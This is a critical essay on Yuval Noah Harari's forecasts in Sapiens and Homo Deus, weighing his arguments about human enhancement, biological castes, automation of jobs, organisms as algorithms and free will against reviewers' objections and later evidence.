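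The claim that other beings will succeed humans is usually a claim about traits. To make it definite, a forecaster has to name the traits, the amount of change and the share of the population that must show it. For example, the forecast might be that by 2200 most people will live past 150, or that most will outperform the best human scores of 2016 on some test of memory. Machery's account is useful here, because a list of the traits that most people had in 2016 would serve as a baseline, and a later observer could count how many had disappeared. Biology doesn't determine how many must disappear before we speak of successors. Legislators face the same problem when they set the age of adulthood, and eighteen works even though nothing special happens on that birthday. But the forecaster has to choose the threshold in advance, because otherwise almost any future could count as fulfilling the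 forecast.

Succession by displacement withstands this debate best, because it is mainly a claim about power. A forecaster can predict that machines will do most of the work, control most of the weapons or make most of the important decisions without a theory of human nature. On Hull's view, the robot is clearly a different kind of thing from the people it displaces, because it has no place on the human branch. On Oderberg's view it might be human, but the people it displaced would have lost just as much control. Oderberg thinks the classification would still matter to them in one respect. Because ordinary and enhanced people would recognise each other as the same kind, he expects a struggle between them to resemble a civil war, which is usually more bitter and leaves deeper scars than a war against foreigners.

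## Homo Deus, 2011 to 2016: the argument that humans will upgrade themselves

*Homo Deus* grew out of the last chapter of *Sapiens*, which appeared in Hebrew in 2011. Harari argued there that natural selection had shaped every organism for almost four billion years and that human design was starting to replace it. Farmers who mated their fattest hens with their slowest cocks had already steered the process a little, but they could work only with traits that chickens had. Genetic engineers can use genes from other species. In 2000 the artist Eduardo Kac paid a French laboratory to put a jellyfish gene into a rabbit embryo, which produced Alba, a rabbit that glowed green.

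Researchers had engineered mice with better memories, and others believed they had found the genes that make one species of vole faithful to its mate, so Harari asked why the same should not work in humans. He added that small alterations inside the brain seemed to have been enough to turn *Homo sapiens* from an insignificant ape into the master of the world, and argued that another small alteration might therefore produce a new type of consciousness. This argument shows only that some small changes have large effects. Countless others during evolution did nothing or did harm, and nobody knows which would improve on the present brain. Harari also remarked that the human genome is only 14 per cent larger than a mouse's, but size means little here, since an onion's genome is about five times as large as ours.

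When Philps (2015), in *Yuval Harari on how mankind is about to control evolution*, asked why a specialist in medieval warfare had taken on the whole species, Harari answered that humankind was about to make probably the most important decisions in its history. In *Sapiens* he had mostly discussed how people might redesign themselves. In *Homo Deus* he added reasons why they would want to, and the complete argument goes like this:

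1. Famine, plague and war have become problems that people can manage.
2. Success breeds ambition, so people will next aim for immortality, happiness and godlike powers.
3. To reach those aims they will need control over the basic workings of the body and brain, and anyone with that control can also redesign them.
4. Three kinds of engineering could provide it: biological engineering, cyborg engineering and the engineering of non-organic beings.
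5. No clear line separates healing from upgrading, so research meant for the sick will also produce upgrades for the healthy.
6. Competition between families and between countries makes it costly to hold back.
7. Small changes will therefore add up until people are no longer human.

*Homo Deus* describes a process in which nobody sets out to replace humanity. Its everyday examples are people who try a more effective antidepressant or give their smartphones a bit more control over their lives.

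### Famine, plague and war

Harari supports the first step with figures for 2012, when about 56 million people died. War killed 120,000 of them, crime 500,000, suicide 800,000 and diabetes 1.5 million. "Sugar is now more dangerous than gunpowder," he concludes. More recent counts come from the World Health Organization, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that records deaths in wars and massacres.

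| Cause of death | 2012, from *Homo Deus* | Later counts |
|---|---|---|
| War and other organised violence | 120,000 | 310,000 in 2022; almost 160,000 in 2024 |
| Crime | 500,000 | 458,000 homicides in 2021 |
| Suicide | 800,000 | 727,000 in 2021 |
| Diabetes | 1.5 million | 1.6 million in 2021 |

Violence therefore probably killed slightly more people than suicide did in 2022, when there were major wars in Ukraine and Ethiopia. This reverses one of Harari's comparisons, though diabetes still killed about twice as many people as violence. The Uppsala researchers counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

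Covid-19 is much stronger evidence against the claim. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. UN agencies estimated that 673 million people were still undernourished in 2024, and UN-backed monitors confirmed famine in part of Sudan that year and in part of Gaza in 2025.

The figures for 2012 are not a good test, because deaths from war and plague cluster in a few years and a count from a quiet year misses them. The Second World War killed around 70 million people. One war on that scale each century would add an average of 700,000 deaths a year, more than all the violent deaths of 2012.

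Harari has stood by his claim. In an essay for the Financial Times in February 2021, he wrote that science had turned epidemics into a manageable challenge, and he blamed the death toll on bad political decisions. A year later, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he argued in The Economist that war had declined because people had made better choices, and that they could reverse the decline because no law of nature guaranteed it. Both comments fit the book's argument, as Prospect (2016) summarised it, that famine, plague and war still threaten millions but people now understand them as technical problems they can solve.

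The scientists who developed Covid vaccines within a year gave him good evidence for that. But this evidence isn't enough to support his argument that success breeds ambition, because people who could have prevented a disaster and didn't have not succeeded. The biological anthropologist Simon Underdown (2016) had already objected in a Times Higher Education review that war, famine and disease still devastated large parts of humanity and that new technology had always reached people unequally.

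Still, the forecast doesn't depend much on this premise. Google founded Calico, a company that studies ageing, in 2013, while the civil war in Syria was killing tens of thousands of people a year. A few rich people and companies can pursue immortality whether or not anyone has dealt with famine. Without the premise, Harari would mainly lose a neat explanation of why the change is coming now.

### From health to godlike power

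Harari uses "gods" to mean beings like Zeus or the Hindu devas, who have foibles and limits. In *Are Humans Becoming More God-Like*, an interview published by General Electric, Harari (2015) lists abilities that people have traditionally ascribed to gods, including designing living beings, reshaping one's own body, controlling the weather, reading minds, communicating instantly over long distances and escaping death. Most people can already communicate instantly by phone, so the word "god" covers some fairly modest achievements as well as spectacular ones.

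He is also more cautious about immortality than his critics sometimes suggest. He writes that medicine has saved people from early death but has not extended the natural human lifespan by a single year. Curing cancer, diabetes and the other main killers would let almost everyone reach ninety. For people to reach 150, doctors would have to regenerate organs and re-engineer the body's most basic processes, and he is not sure this will be possible by 2100. In 2015 he guessed that people who expected to overcome death within fifty or sixty years would be "hugely disappointed".

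The argument's third step connects long life with redesign. In an extract from the book, Harari argues that if people could engineer ageing and misery out of their bodies, the same power would probably let them redesign those bodies in almost any way they liked, and they could buy the strength of Hercules or the wisdom of Athena. This is doubtful, because repairing a body and improving it are different skills. A doctor who treats ageing can aim for the condition of a healthy 25-year-old, but has no superhuman mind to use as a model. Someone might therefore live to 150 without ever being wiser than people are now.

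Harari also writes about humanity as if it were one person with a plan. The opening chapter, *The New Human Agenda*, begins with humanity waking up, washing its face and checking its diary. The philosopher John Gray, reviewing the book in the New Statesman in 2017, objected that no such agent exists, only human animals with their old enmities and divisions. He thought that treating humanity as a single agent muddled the whole argument. Harari had said, for example, that nobody could slow technical change because nobody knows where the brakes are. Gray replied that even if someone found them, a rival would soon speed things up again.

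Gray is right about the language, but his reply makes Harari's forecast more plausible, because if rivalry is enough to keep research going, upgrading can happen without anyone choosing it as a common project. His objection is stronger against the idea that upgrading will have a single result. Gray expected governments and powerful corporations to create many kinds of posthuman, which cults and criminal gangs would also use if they could obtain them. He thought these posthumans would resemble a "warring pantheon" that kept changing and had no final form.

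Techno-humanism is Harari's name for the creed that humans should upgrade themselves to stay in charge. Its followers agree that the era of *Homo sapiens* is over and want to create a superior model, by gentler methods than the Nazis used. Gray asks who would decide what counts as superior. Harari also sees a difficulty in humanists' treating human wishes as the final authority, since people who can redesign their wishes can no longer appeal to them in that way. ACM Ubiquity's *An Evolutionary Singularity* quotes the question "What do we want to want?", which ended Harari's chapter in *Sapiens*.

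### The three routes

Biological engineers would work on the body we already have by rewriting its genes, rewiring its brain circuits and changing its chemistry. Harari argues that fairly small differences in genes, hormones and neurons separate *Homo erectus*, who made flint knives, from the people who make spaceships, and he sees no reason to think that human evolution is over.

Cyborg engineering would join the body to devices. *Sapiens* describes Jesse Sullivan, an American electrician who lost both arms in 2001 and now moves a pair of bionic ones by thought. In *Homo Deus* Harari imagines a doctor in Stockholm who performs emergency surgery in Tokyo, in Chicago and on a space station on Mars without leaving her office. She needs only a fast internet connection and bionic eyes and hands. The operations on Earth are realistic, since surgeons in New York used a remotely controlled robot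 in 2001 to remove the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The patient on Mars would probably die, because even at the speed of light a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to get there. The surgeons in New York were ordinary people, which suggests that technology can greatly extend people's reach without changing their bodies.

The boldest engineers would do without organic parts and create intelligent software. Such beings would not need air or water, so they could settle on other planets far more easily than we can. Harari speculates that they might found a galactic empire.

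Harari presents all three routes as ways of "upgrading humans into gods". The first two would change people, but writing a new program does not in itself upgrade a human. Unless people can move their minds into the software, as Moravec hoped, it would succeed humans by displacing them. What patients and parents want can explain why people would take the first two routes, but to explain why anyone would build the software, Harari has to appeal to what employers and armies want.

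### Healing, upgrading and the neighbours' children

Harari thinks the blurred line between treatment and enhancement makes the research hard to stop. His example in *Homo Deus* is Viagra. Pfizer developed it to treat blood-pressure problems, doctors found that it also restored sexual function, and healthy men then took it to exceed their normal performance. In *Sapiens* he imagined a cure for Alzheimer's disease that also greatly improved the memories of healthy people. He thought that nobody could ban such research and that no police force could restrict the drug to patients.

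He is probably right that nobody would ban it. But the example assumes that whatever repairs a damaged memory will also improve a sound one, and medicine often doesn't work like that. Insulin saves the lives of people with diabetes, but it doesn't help healthy people and can kill them. The argument applies only to treatments that also raise a capacity above the normal level, and researchers have to discover which ones do.

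Harari describes a way to enhance children without editing their genes. If doctors could create hundreds of embryos from a couple's cells, the parents could pick the one with the best combination of their own natural genes. After a few generations, he writes, "you could easily end up with superhumans (or a creepy dystopia)". Parents with doubts would feel pressure to take part so that their child did not lag behind the neighbours' children. Governments would feel the same pressure if North Korea seemed to be producing geniuses.

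To see how the pressure works, suppose an enhancement costs a family 1 unit, being ahead of the neighbours is worth 3, and being behind them is worth −3.

| | Neighbours don't enhance | Neighbours enhance |
|---|---|---|
| **We don't enhance** | 0 | −3 |
| **We enhance** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |

We are better off enhancing whatever the neighbours do, and they reason the same way. Both families therefore end up with −1, even if nobody wants that outcome, although both would have had 0 if neither had started.

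This holds only when people value being ahead and nothing enforces restraint. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, reviewing *Homo Deus* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, points out that ambitious parents often want their children to be taller or cleverer *than their peers*, and he thinks genetic enhancement should not serve that wish. He would welcome treatments that preserved everyone's hearing and memory into old age, because people benefit from these even if all their neighbours have them too. Families competing to put their children ahead would be grateful for a ban that worked. Whether one could work is a political question, and the North Korean example suggests that national laws would not be enough. But parents can buy only what engineers know how to make, so competition can speed up an existing technology but can't guarantee that engineers will invent a new one.

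### Biological castes

In a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published by the online magazine Edge, Harari argued that enhancement could divide people in a way that healing does not. Healing is egalitarian, he said, because it aims to bring everyone up to the same norm, while upgrading has no norm that could apply to everyone. In his 2017 Carnegie Council lecture, he said that kings were wrong to think they were more capable than peasants, but that rich people who bought better bodies and brains really would be more capable. He called the resulting groups "biological castes" and thought the gap between them would be almost impossible to close.

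Harari argues that upgrades may not spread from the rich to nearly everybody as vaccines and antibiotics did, because the reasons those medicines spread may no longer apply. Twentieth-century states needed millions of healthy soldiers and workers, so even Hitler and Stalin paid for clinics, schools and sewers. Once armies rely on drones and small professional forces, and machines do most of the work, governments will have less reason to keep the masses healthy, and still less to upgrade them.

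Kahneman found the idea of unnecessary people interesting and frightening, and pressed Harari on it. He recalled worrying as a graduate student, more than fifty years earlier, that computers would displace people, but the problem had not turned out to be urgent. Harari compared such warnings to the boy who cried wolf, except that each time the wolf is closer. Kahneman asked who would decide what to do with the superfluous people. Harari had no solution, but guessed that people would have plenty of food and little meaning in their lives, and that most would make do with drugs and computer games. Kahneman remarked that people who cannot work "can still kill people". Harari replied that medieval peasant risings had all failed, and that the power of the masses was specific to the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when rulers needed them.

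The theory about mass medicine explains part of the history, but several facts don't fit it. Rich countries spend more on health care for each old person than for each young one, though few old people are soldiers or workers. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but public spending on health kept rising in both. One likely reason is that old people vote, and another is that rich families can catch infections from poor ones.

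HIV treatment is another counterexample. Underdown cited the disease as an example of how unequal medicine is, writing that it was still a death sentence in Africa. But by the end of 2016, more than half of all people living with HIV were receiving treatment, most of them in Africa. Foreign governments that did not need them as soldiers or workers had paid for much of it. In early 2025 the American government froze most of its foreign aid, so Harari could reply that such generosity is fragile.

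Recent wars have also weakened Harari's claim, which he made to Kahneman, that the age of mass armies was over. In 2017 he said that most humans were already militarily useless. But in September 2022 Russia called up 300,000 reservists to fight in Ukraine, and both sides have since struggled to find enough soldiers. Drones have done much of the killing, which supports his view of where war is heading, but he was wrong to say that the change had already happened.

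None of this rules out castes, because Harari needs only the weaker claim that a treatment may stay expensive and its first buyers may pass the benefits on to their children. Even a thirty-year delay in wider access could matter a good deal if the first children to receive the treatment used their advantage to keep it from others.

### The constant mind

Harari claims that the deep structures of the mind have stayed the same, so the coming change looks like a break with all previous history. In his lecture he looked further back than the Bible, to the people who painted the caves at Lascaux, and said that we still have their bodies, brains and minds.

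Readers may still recognise themselves in the works of Sophocles and Confucius, but these works survived because later generations kept finding something in them, while people discarded or forgot many others. Translators and teachers also give readers a lot of help. Readers' recognition suggests that some feelings are widely shared, but it is little evidence of how ancient people perceived, remembered or paid attention.

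Harari himself gives evidence for the other side. He writes in *Homo Deus* that archaic humans probably used smell far more than we do, even smelling fear in one another, and that we have since lost much of our ability to smell, dream and pay attention. He also complains that psychologists have mainly studied Westerners. In one leading journal, 96 per cent of the people tested came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If he is right, nobody has the data to say which mental structures are common to people today, let alone to everyone since the Stone Age.

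Harari gave a more striking example in his conversation with Kahneman, who had wondered whether rigid social arrangements could keep up with technology. Harari said that an evolutionary psychologist in 1800 would confidently have predicted that people could not live without their extended families and villages. Within two centuries the state and the market had taken over most of what families and villages did, and many people now live more or less alone. He concluded that *Homo sapiens* is "even more malleable than we tend to think".

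The best defence of the premise is that it concerns only inborn structures. A baby born when the Lascaux caves were painted, if raised in Stockholm today, would probably grow up much like the other children. That is plausible, although human genes have changed somewhat since then, as the spread of milk digestion among adults shows. On this reading, it is consistent to claim that the mind stays constant for thousands of years and then changes once engineers can alter the genes and circuits behind it.

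But this defence creates a problem for the last step of the argument. If only inborn structures count, giving more control to a smartphone doesn't move people away from being human, just as learning to read didn't. If phones and antidepressants count, farming and city life should too, and then the mind has not been constant. Harari uses the narrow sense of what counts when he says that the future will break with the past, but he needs the wide sense to say that this break has already begun.

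### Predicting what nobody can grasp

Harari says that people with present-day minds "by definition cannot fathom" what technologies for changing minds will lead to. He calls attempts to predict the world of 2100 or 2200 a waste of time, because any worthwhile prediction would have to allow for re-engineered minds. When TIME asked him what a superhuman would do all day, he answered that we have no idea. Yet he expects *Homo sapiens* to disappear within a century or two, says that our descendants will love and hate on a grander scale than we do, and speculates about their galactic empire.

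Part of this tension goes away if we separate the period before the change from the period after it. Harari told Kahneman that nobody could imagine life once brains and computers interact directly, but that one could say something about the period before, when the gaps between classes and countries would probably widen. He can therefore predict when the change will come and still claim ignorance of what follows. But the galactic empire and the grander loves would come after the change, so by his own rule he should have left them out.

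To predict that an upgraded elite will neglect everyone else, Harari has to assume that its members will still want roughly what rich people want now. If engineers have altered their desires, they might be kinder than we are, or have no interest in status. His warning about castes is therefore reasonable if the elite gain only longer lives and better memories, but it becomes guesswork if their motives change too.

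He also overstates our ignorance. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict who will win. Although we can't predict much about future beings, we can likewise expect almost any of them to need energy and materials and to prefer not to break down, whatever else they want.

### When would people stop being human?

The argument ends with people changing one feature after another until they are no longer human. Since each change is small, one can use the same description to argue for the opposite conclusion:

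1. People alive in 2016 are human.
2. If one generation is human, a slightly altered next generation is human too.
3. So every later generation is human, however much it differs from the people of 2016.

This reasoning must be flawed, because applied in reverse it would make our apelike ancestors human too. Gradual change can produce a real difference even if nobody can find the dividing line, just as a strip of paint can change from red to yellow with no visible boundary. But people agree on what clear cases of red and yellow look like, while theories of human nature differ on what makes someone human and therefore on which cases are clear.

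Harari's comparisons with Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* don't supply a criterion. He also said at the Hay Festival in Wales, according to BioEdge, that our successors would be as different from us as we are from chimpanzees. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees at least six million years ago, and from those of Neanderthals well under a million years ago. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* also interbred, and most people alive today carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Because Harari's forecast covers both comparisons, it hardly limits how different our successors will be.

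A definite version of his claim would name traits instead of a species:

*If research and competition continue as they do now, then by 2200 the most powerful people on Earth will typically live longer than anyone had by 2016 and outperform everyone tested by 2016 at memory and reasoning, because engineers altered their bodies or brains.*

The claim that some people will upgrade themselves beyond the human range of 2016 includes most of what alarms Harari's readers. His prediction that people like us will disappear is much stronger, because it also requires that hardly anyone remain within that range. Competition among the rich could produce some upgraded people while billions stayed as they are, and Harari expects many of those billions to be unable to afford upgrades.

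### A concrete prediction, or only a possibility?

Harari often denies that he is predicting anything. Thornhill (2016) notes in *Planet of the apps*, a Financial Times review, that Harari asks readers to treat his scenarios as possibilities rather than prophecies. Harari also told TIME that "this is not a prophecy". When Kahneman asked about the distinction, Harari said that a weather forecaster narrows many possible outcomes to one or two, whereas a historian's job is to show people possibilities they had not considered. He tells his students that he hopes they will know less after three years than when they arrived.

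Harari also has a principled reason for modesty, which he calls the paradox of historical knowledge. Knowledge is useless if it doesn't change how people behave, but if it does, it soon goes out of date. Someone who publishes a warning may therefore hope that it turns out to be wrong.

Yet when the General Electric interviewer asked how humans would become divine, Harari called this "a concrete prediction", not a metaphor. He added that if humankind carried on with its present economic, scientific and political patterns, humans were "very likely" to upgrade themselves into gods within a century or two at most. He took both attitudes in the 2017 lecture, calling it very likely near the beginning that *Homo sapiens* would disappear and saying at the end that what he had outlined "are not forecasts".

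The most charitable reading is that Harari makes a conditional forecast: upgrading is very likely if present patterns continue, but people can still choose to change them. This is coherent, but it implies more than a mere possibility. For example, if there is an even chance that the patterns will continue, and a 90 per cent chance of upgrading if they do, the overall chance of upgrading is at least 45 per cent. To consider upgrading a remote possibility, he would have to believe that the patterns will probably change, but he gives no sign of believing that and says instead that nobody knows where the brakes are.

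A conditional forecast is also hard to refute. If nobody has upgraded by 2200, an admirer can say that people heeded the warning. To rule this out, Harari would have to say in advance which policy changes would count as a departure from business as usual. Kitcher sees a similar problem in the book's ending, which poses three questions about subjects on which Harari has already made firm statements and based many conclusions. He asks whether the whole book should have consisted of questions.

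### The reviewers' objections to his method

Kitcher also asks what the sources for a history of tomorrow could be. If they are present trends, he thinks Harari chose among them too freely. Harari mentions climate change, nuclear weapons and inequality only in passing, although any of them might disrupt his projections. Kitcher adds that anyone who appreciates how hard complex human traits are to explain would expect much less progress than Harari does in understanding the biology of behaviour. Upgrading could still happen, but together these objections make "very likely" difficult to justify.

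In *A Big History of the Future*, Ian Hesketh traces the problems with *Homo Deus* to its genre, big history, which places humanity in a story that begins with the Big Bang and usually ends with a look at the future. Hesketh thinks such books aren't really histories, because they describe processes instead of people and borrow scientific ideas without the scrutiny that historians give to their evidence. Harari, for instance, relies on the view that evolution is a series of accidents and that humans might easily never have appeared. He doesn't discuss the rival view of the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who stresses that similar forms of life have evolved many times along separate paths. Harari also attributes bold claims to "the life sciences" as if all biologists agreed, including the claim that organisms are algorithms, which Hesketh calls Harari's own interpretation.

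The complaint about sources is serious because readers can't tell which claims come from biology and which are Harari's own. It matters less for the argument about upgrading than for the book as a whole, because whether doctors can lengthen life or improve memory doesn't depend on how likely humans were to evolve. Harari's main contributions as a historian are the claims that famine, plague and war are under control, that states looked after the masses because they needed them, and that the mind has stayed the same. Written evidence exists for testing all three, and he needed to examine it more closely.

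The Economist was harsher, calling the book "a glib work, full of corner-cutting sleights of hand". It complained that Harari often mentions biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence but rarely engages with them seriously. His account of the three routes supports this complaint, since he lists devices and experiments without estimating how difficult the next stage would be. The political theorist David Runciman, in The Guardian, admired the book's originality and style, and objected more to its attitude. He wrote that Harari plainly cares about what humans do to animals but discusses the prospects of *Homo sapiens* with "lofty insouciance". Harari could accept this criticism of how he values the outcome without changing his forecast.

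Hesketh found the same detachment refreshing, given how humans have treated other animals. He thought most readers would find the last hundred pages, on algorithms and data, insightful, but he did not see what Harari gained by attaching them to a history of evolution.

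## Homo Deus on algorithms: the argument that humans will become obsolete

In the last part of *Homo Deus*, Harari argues that most people could lose their place in the world without changing at all, because machines will do everything that anyone needs them for. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from the book, dismisses as "wishful thinking" the idea that humans will always have some ability that machines lack. With steps added from other chapters, the argument goes like this:

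1. Every organism, including a human being, is a collection of algorithms shaped by natural selection.
2. What an algorithm can do doesn't depend on the material that runs it. Two beads plus two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
3. So there is no reason to think that people can do anything that machines will never match or surpass.
4. Machines can be intelligent without being conscious.
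5. Armies and firms need intelligence, but they don't need consciousness.
6. So once machines do the work better, most people will lose their economic and military value.
7. Machines will also come to know people better than they know themselves, so people will let machines decide for them.

Homo Deus forecasts that algorithms will succeed humans by displacing them. The book also describes a creed, Dataism, whose followers would say that nothing important is lost if this happens. That is a value judgement, and it needs support that the forecast does not.

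### Organisms as algorithms

Harari defines an algorithm as a methodical set of steps for calculating, solving problems and reaching decisions. One of his examples is a vending machine that makes tea by dropping a tea bag into a cup and adding boiling water, sugar and milk. He says the person who presses the button is also an algorithm, though a far more complicated one that works through sensations, emotions and thoughts.

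Hesketh regards the claim that organisms are algorithms as Harari's own interpretation of biology, and connects it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that natural selection works like an algorithm, a simple procedure that nature repeats. Harari went further and said that the organisms natural selection produces are also algorithms. This doesn't follow, because an algorithm can produce something that isn't an algorithm, as a recipe produces a cake.

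The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan makes a related objection in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022). She argues that a brain is part of a body, and the body is part of a world that living things constantly alter. For example, a beaver that dams a stream creates a lake that affects every other creature nearby, sometimes for centuries. She concludes that people are not "mere algorithms".

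She and Hesketh are probably right, but Harari's forecast could still come true. Aeroplanes fly faster than birds without working like them, and a machine could likewise drive or diagnose better than a person even if nothing in the person resembled a program. The forecast also wouldn't follow if Harari were right that organisms are algorithms. Machines could then in principle do what brains do, but we still wouldn't know whether engineers would manage it in ten years or a thousand.

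### Intelligence without consciousness

In *Yuval Harari*, an interview by journalist Ezra Klein, Harari distinguishes intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel things. Mammals solve problems partly by feeling, so the two have always occurred together. He says computers have become far more intelligent in recent decades but no more conscious. In his Edge conversation with Kahneman, he guessed that they might not become conscious for 500 years, if ever.

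These claims fit awkwardly with the start of his argument. Harari thinks that humans are conscious algorithms and that material makes no difference to what an algorithm does. Someone who believes this has some reason to expect that a machine with the right program would be conscious too. The legal philosopher Allan McCay (2018) points this out in a note in *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia*. He mentions functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, and thinks Harari needs a reason to reject it. Harari could reply that material may matter for feeling even though it doesn't matter for arithmetic. But he admits that nobody knows how brains produce feelings, so he can't be confident that machines will lack them. His forecast about work doesn't depend on this, because a conscious machine could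 replace a taxi driver just as well.

Harari also argues that specialisation has made people easier to replace. To replace a hunter-gatherer, a robot would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth, coordinate a charge with a dozen others and bandage wounds with herbs, whereas a cardiologist's work is much narrower. He writes that 99 per cent of human abilities are redundant for most jobs.

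McCay's main objection, based on the work of David Hodgson, an Australian judge who also wrote philosophy, is that many jobs do need consciousness. Hodgson thought people reason in two ways. In formal reasoning, such as arithmetic, rules determine the answer. In what he called plausible reasoning, the reasons are inconclusive and of different kinds. For example, a judge may have to weigh an old letter against a witness who contradicts it but seems honest, and no rule sets how much an honest manner counts for. Hodgson believed the judge responds to the whole situation as a single conscious experience. Each such experience is unique, while laws and algorithms apply to classes of things, so he concluded that no algorithm could determine the response. If he is right, machines without consciousness will lack something that judges, architects, social workers and scientists all need.

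But rules can deal with unique situations. A chess program often meets new positions, and it weighs the safety of a king against an extra pawn, which is a different kind of advantage. Hodgson also argued that consciousness must do something useful, or evolution would not have favoured it. *Homo Deus* mentions the alternative that consciousness is a by-product, like the noise of a jet engine. Even if feelings do help people to judge, a machine might reach equally good judgements in another way, and that would be enough for an employer.

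McCay doesn't claim to have proved Hodgson right, and he accepts that the argument offers no reassurance once machines are conscious. He also suggests a weaker version, in which weighing unlike things is merely very hard to automate. That would only delay the emergence of the useless class, and language models have made the delay look shorter since 2022.

### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

Harari's best-known evidence on employment comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read descriptions of 70 occupations. They marked an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Frey and Osborne then took nine scores for each occupation from an American government database, for how much the work requires abilities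 such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. A program learned how the scores related to the marks, then estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 employed 47 per cent of American workers.

To test the program, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the marks they had given the other half. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This shows that their marks were consistent, but the marks could still be wrong, because the program would have learned any mistake they made in judging what machines could do.

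Harari attaches a date to the results, writing that there is a 99 per cent probability that telemarketers and insurance underwriters will lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033. Frey and Osborne wrote only of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs machines would actually take, because they had left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. Harari also says that archaeologists are safe, with a probability of 0.7 per cent, partly because their work makes too little profit for anyone to automate it. But the calculation used only the nine scores, which did not include profit.

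The most influential criticism came from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn in a 2016 paper for the OECD. They argued that people with the same job title do different things, and that many jobs thought to be at high risk include tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with customers face to face. Using surveys of what individual workers did, they estimated that about 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. Frey and Osborne may also have underestimated the risk to some jobs. They thought that mathematicians, scientists and others whose work needs originality were among the safest, which now looks doubtful.

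The 47 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence for any particular date, but Harari's argument doesn't depend on it. His better evidence is that experts have often been wrong about what machines would never do. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave truck driving as an example of a job computers could not take over in the foreseeable future, and within ten years Google was testing driverless cars on public roads.

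### From useless to worthless

Klein doubted that people would run out of work. He pointed out that most Americans once farmed, and that some now teach yoga or make podcasts, which nobody strictly needs. People could already learn from books, he argued, but they still pay for teachers because they like being with other people. Harari answered that machines had taken over physical work and were now taking over mental work, and that he knew of no third kind of ability people could fall back on. He also expected computers to read emotions better than any doctor could. This doesn't fully answer Klein's point, because someone who wants a human teacher may not be satisfied with a machine, even if it reads her emotions better.

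Economists have another argument for Klein's side. Suppose that in an hour a machine can diagnose 100 patients or clean 10 rooms, while a person can diagnose 1 patient or clean 1 room. Although the machine is better at both, it gives up 10 diagnoses for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only 1. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to keep them on diagnosis and pay people to clean. But if anyone can rent another machine for $1 an hour, nobody has to pay a person more than 10 cents to clean a room.

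So whether a useless class emerges depends on how cheaply machines can do the work as well as on how well they do it. Harari wrote that training one doctor takes about ten years, but that once engineers perfected Watson, IBM's medical program, there could be as many copies as anyone wanted. This point about copying holds for any program that works, although Watson itself was a poor example. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022 after disappointing results.

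Harari told Klein that people would be useless to the economic, military and political system, not to their mothers or children. His argument that governments would then stop caring for them relies on his theory that states looked after the masses because they needed them. In Thompson's interview *The Post-Human World*, he conceded that Scandinavian countries might go on supporting people they didn't need because of their strong welfare tradition. He was less hopeful about Nigeria, South Africa and China. The outcome would therefore depend on politics as well as technology.

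Harari also suggests that algorithms might come to own property. Companies are already legal persons, and 5,000 years ago gods such as Enki owned much of the land in Sumer, so he asks why an algorithm could not own a transport empire. But priests managed Enki's land, and people run companies. An algorithm that both owned a company and made its decisions would be new, and much closer to succession than a change in property law alone.

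### Brain scans and free will

Harari thinks that liberal societies rest on a belief in free will and that science has refuted this belief. He accepts that people can act on their desires, as a parrot can when it wants a cracker, but he denies that anyone chooses their desires. He argues that desires come from brain processes that are either determined or random, and that neither kind of process makes a choice free.

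Harari argues that evolution would be impossible if animals chose freely, because natural selection would have nothing to act on. But selection needs only inherited differences that affect choices on average. If some animals inherit a keener sense of danger and usually choose better because of it, they will leave more offspring, even if each choice is free.

His other argument comes from experiments in which scientists predict which of two switches a person will press before the person is aware of deciding. The best-known study is from 2008, by Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues. Fourteen people lay in a brain scanner with a button at each index finger. They pressed either one whenever they felt like it, and used a stream of letters on a screen to report when they had decided. A program found patterns in the scans that predicted left or right about seven seconds before the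 reported decision, or up to ten after allowing for the delay in the scanner's signal. Its predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A 60 per cent success rate suggests that something in the brain was already biasing people towards one side, but not that the brain had already decided. The choice was also unusual, since nobody had any reason to prefer left or right. In earlier experiments that the physiologist Benjamin Libet published in 1983, electrical activity began to build up about a third of a second before people reported an urge to move. Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued in 2012 that this build-up could be random fluctuation, which triggers movement when it happens to be high. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with real ones, in which people decided which of two charities would get $1,000. They found the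 usual build-up before the arbitrary choices and almost none before the real ones. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how people choose a career or a husband.

Even perfect prediction would not convince compatibilists that people lack free will, because they think a choice can be both caused and free. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed one version of this view in 1971, in which people are free when they act on desires that they want to act on. By this standard, a smoker who longs to be rid of her craving does not smoke freely. A nurse goes to work freely if she likes wanting to help people, even though her upbringing explains that desire. McCay notes that Harari is attacking only the libertarian idea of free will, which requires choices that are neither determined nor random. Dennett thought of minds as mechanisms and, as a compatibilist, still believed in free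 will.

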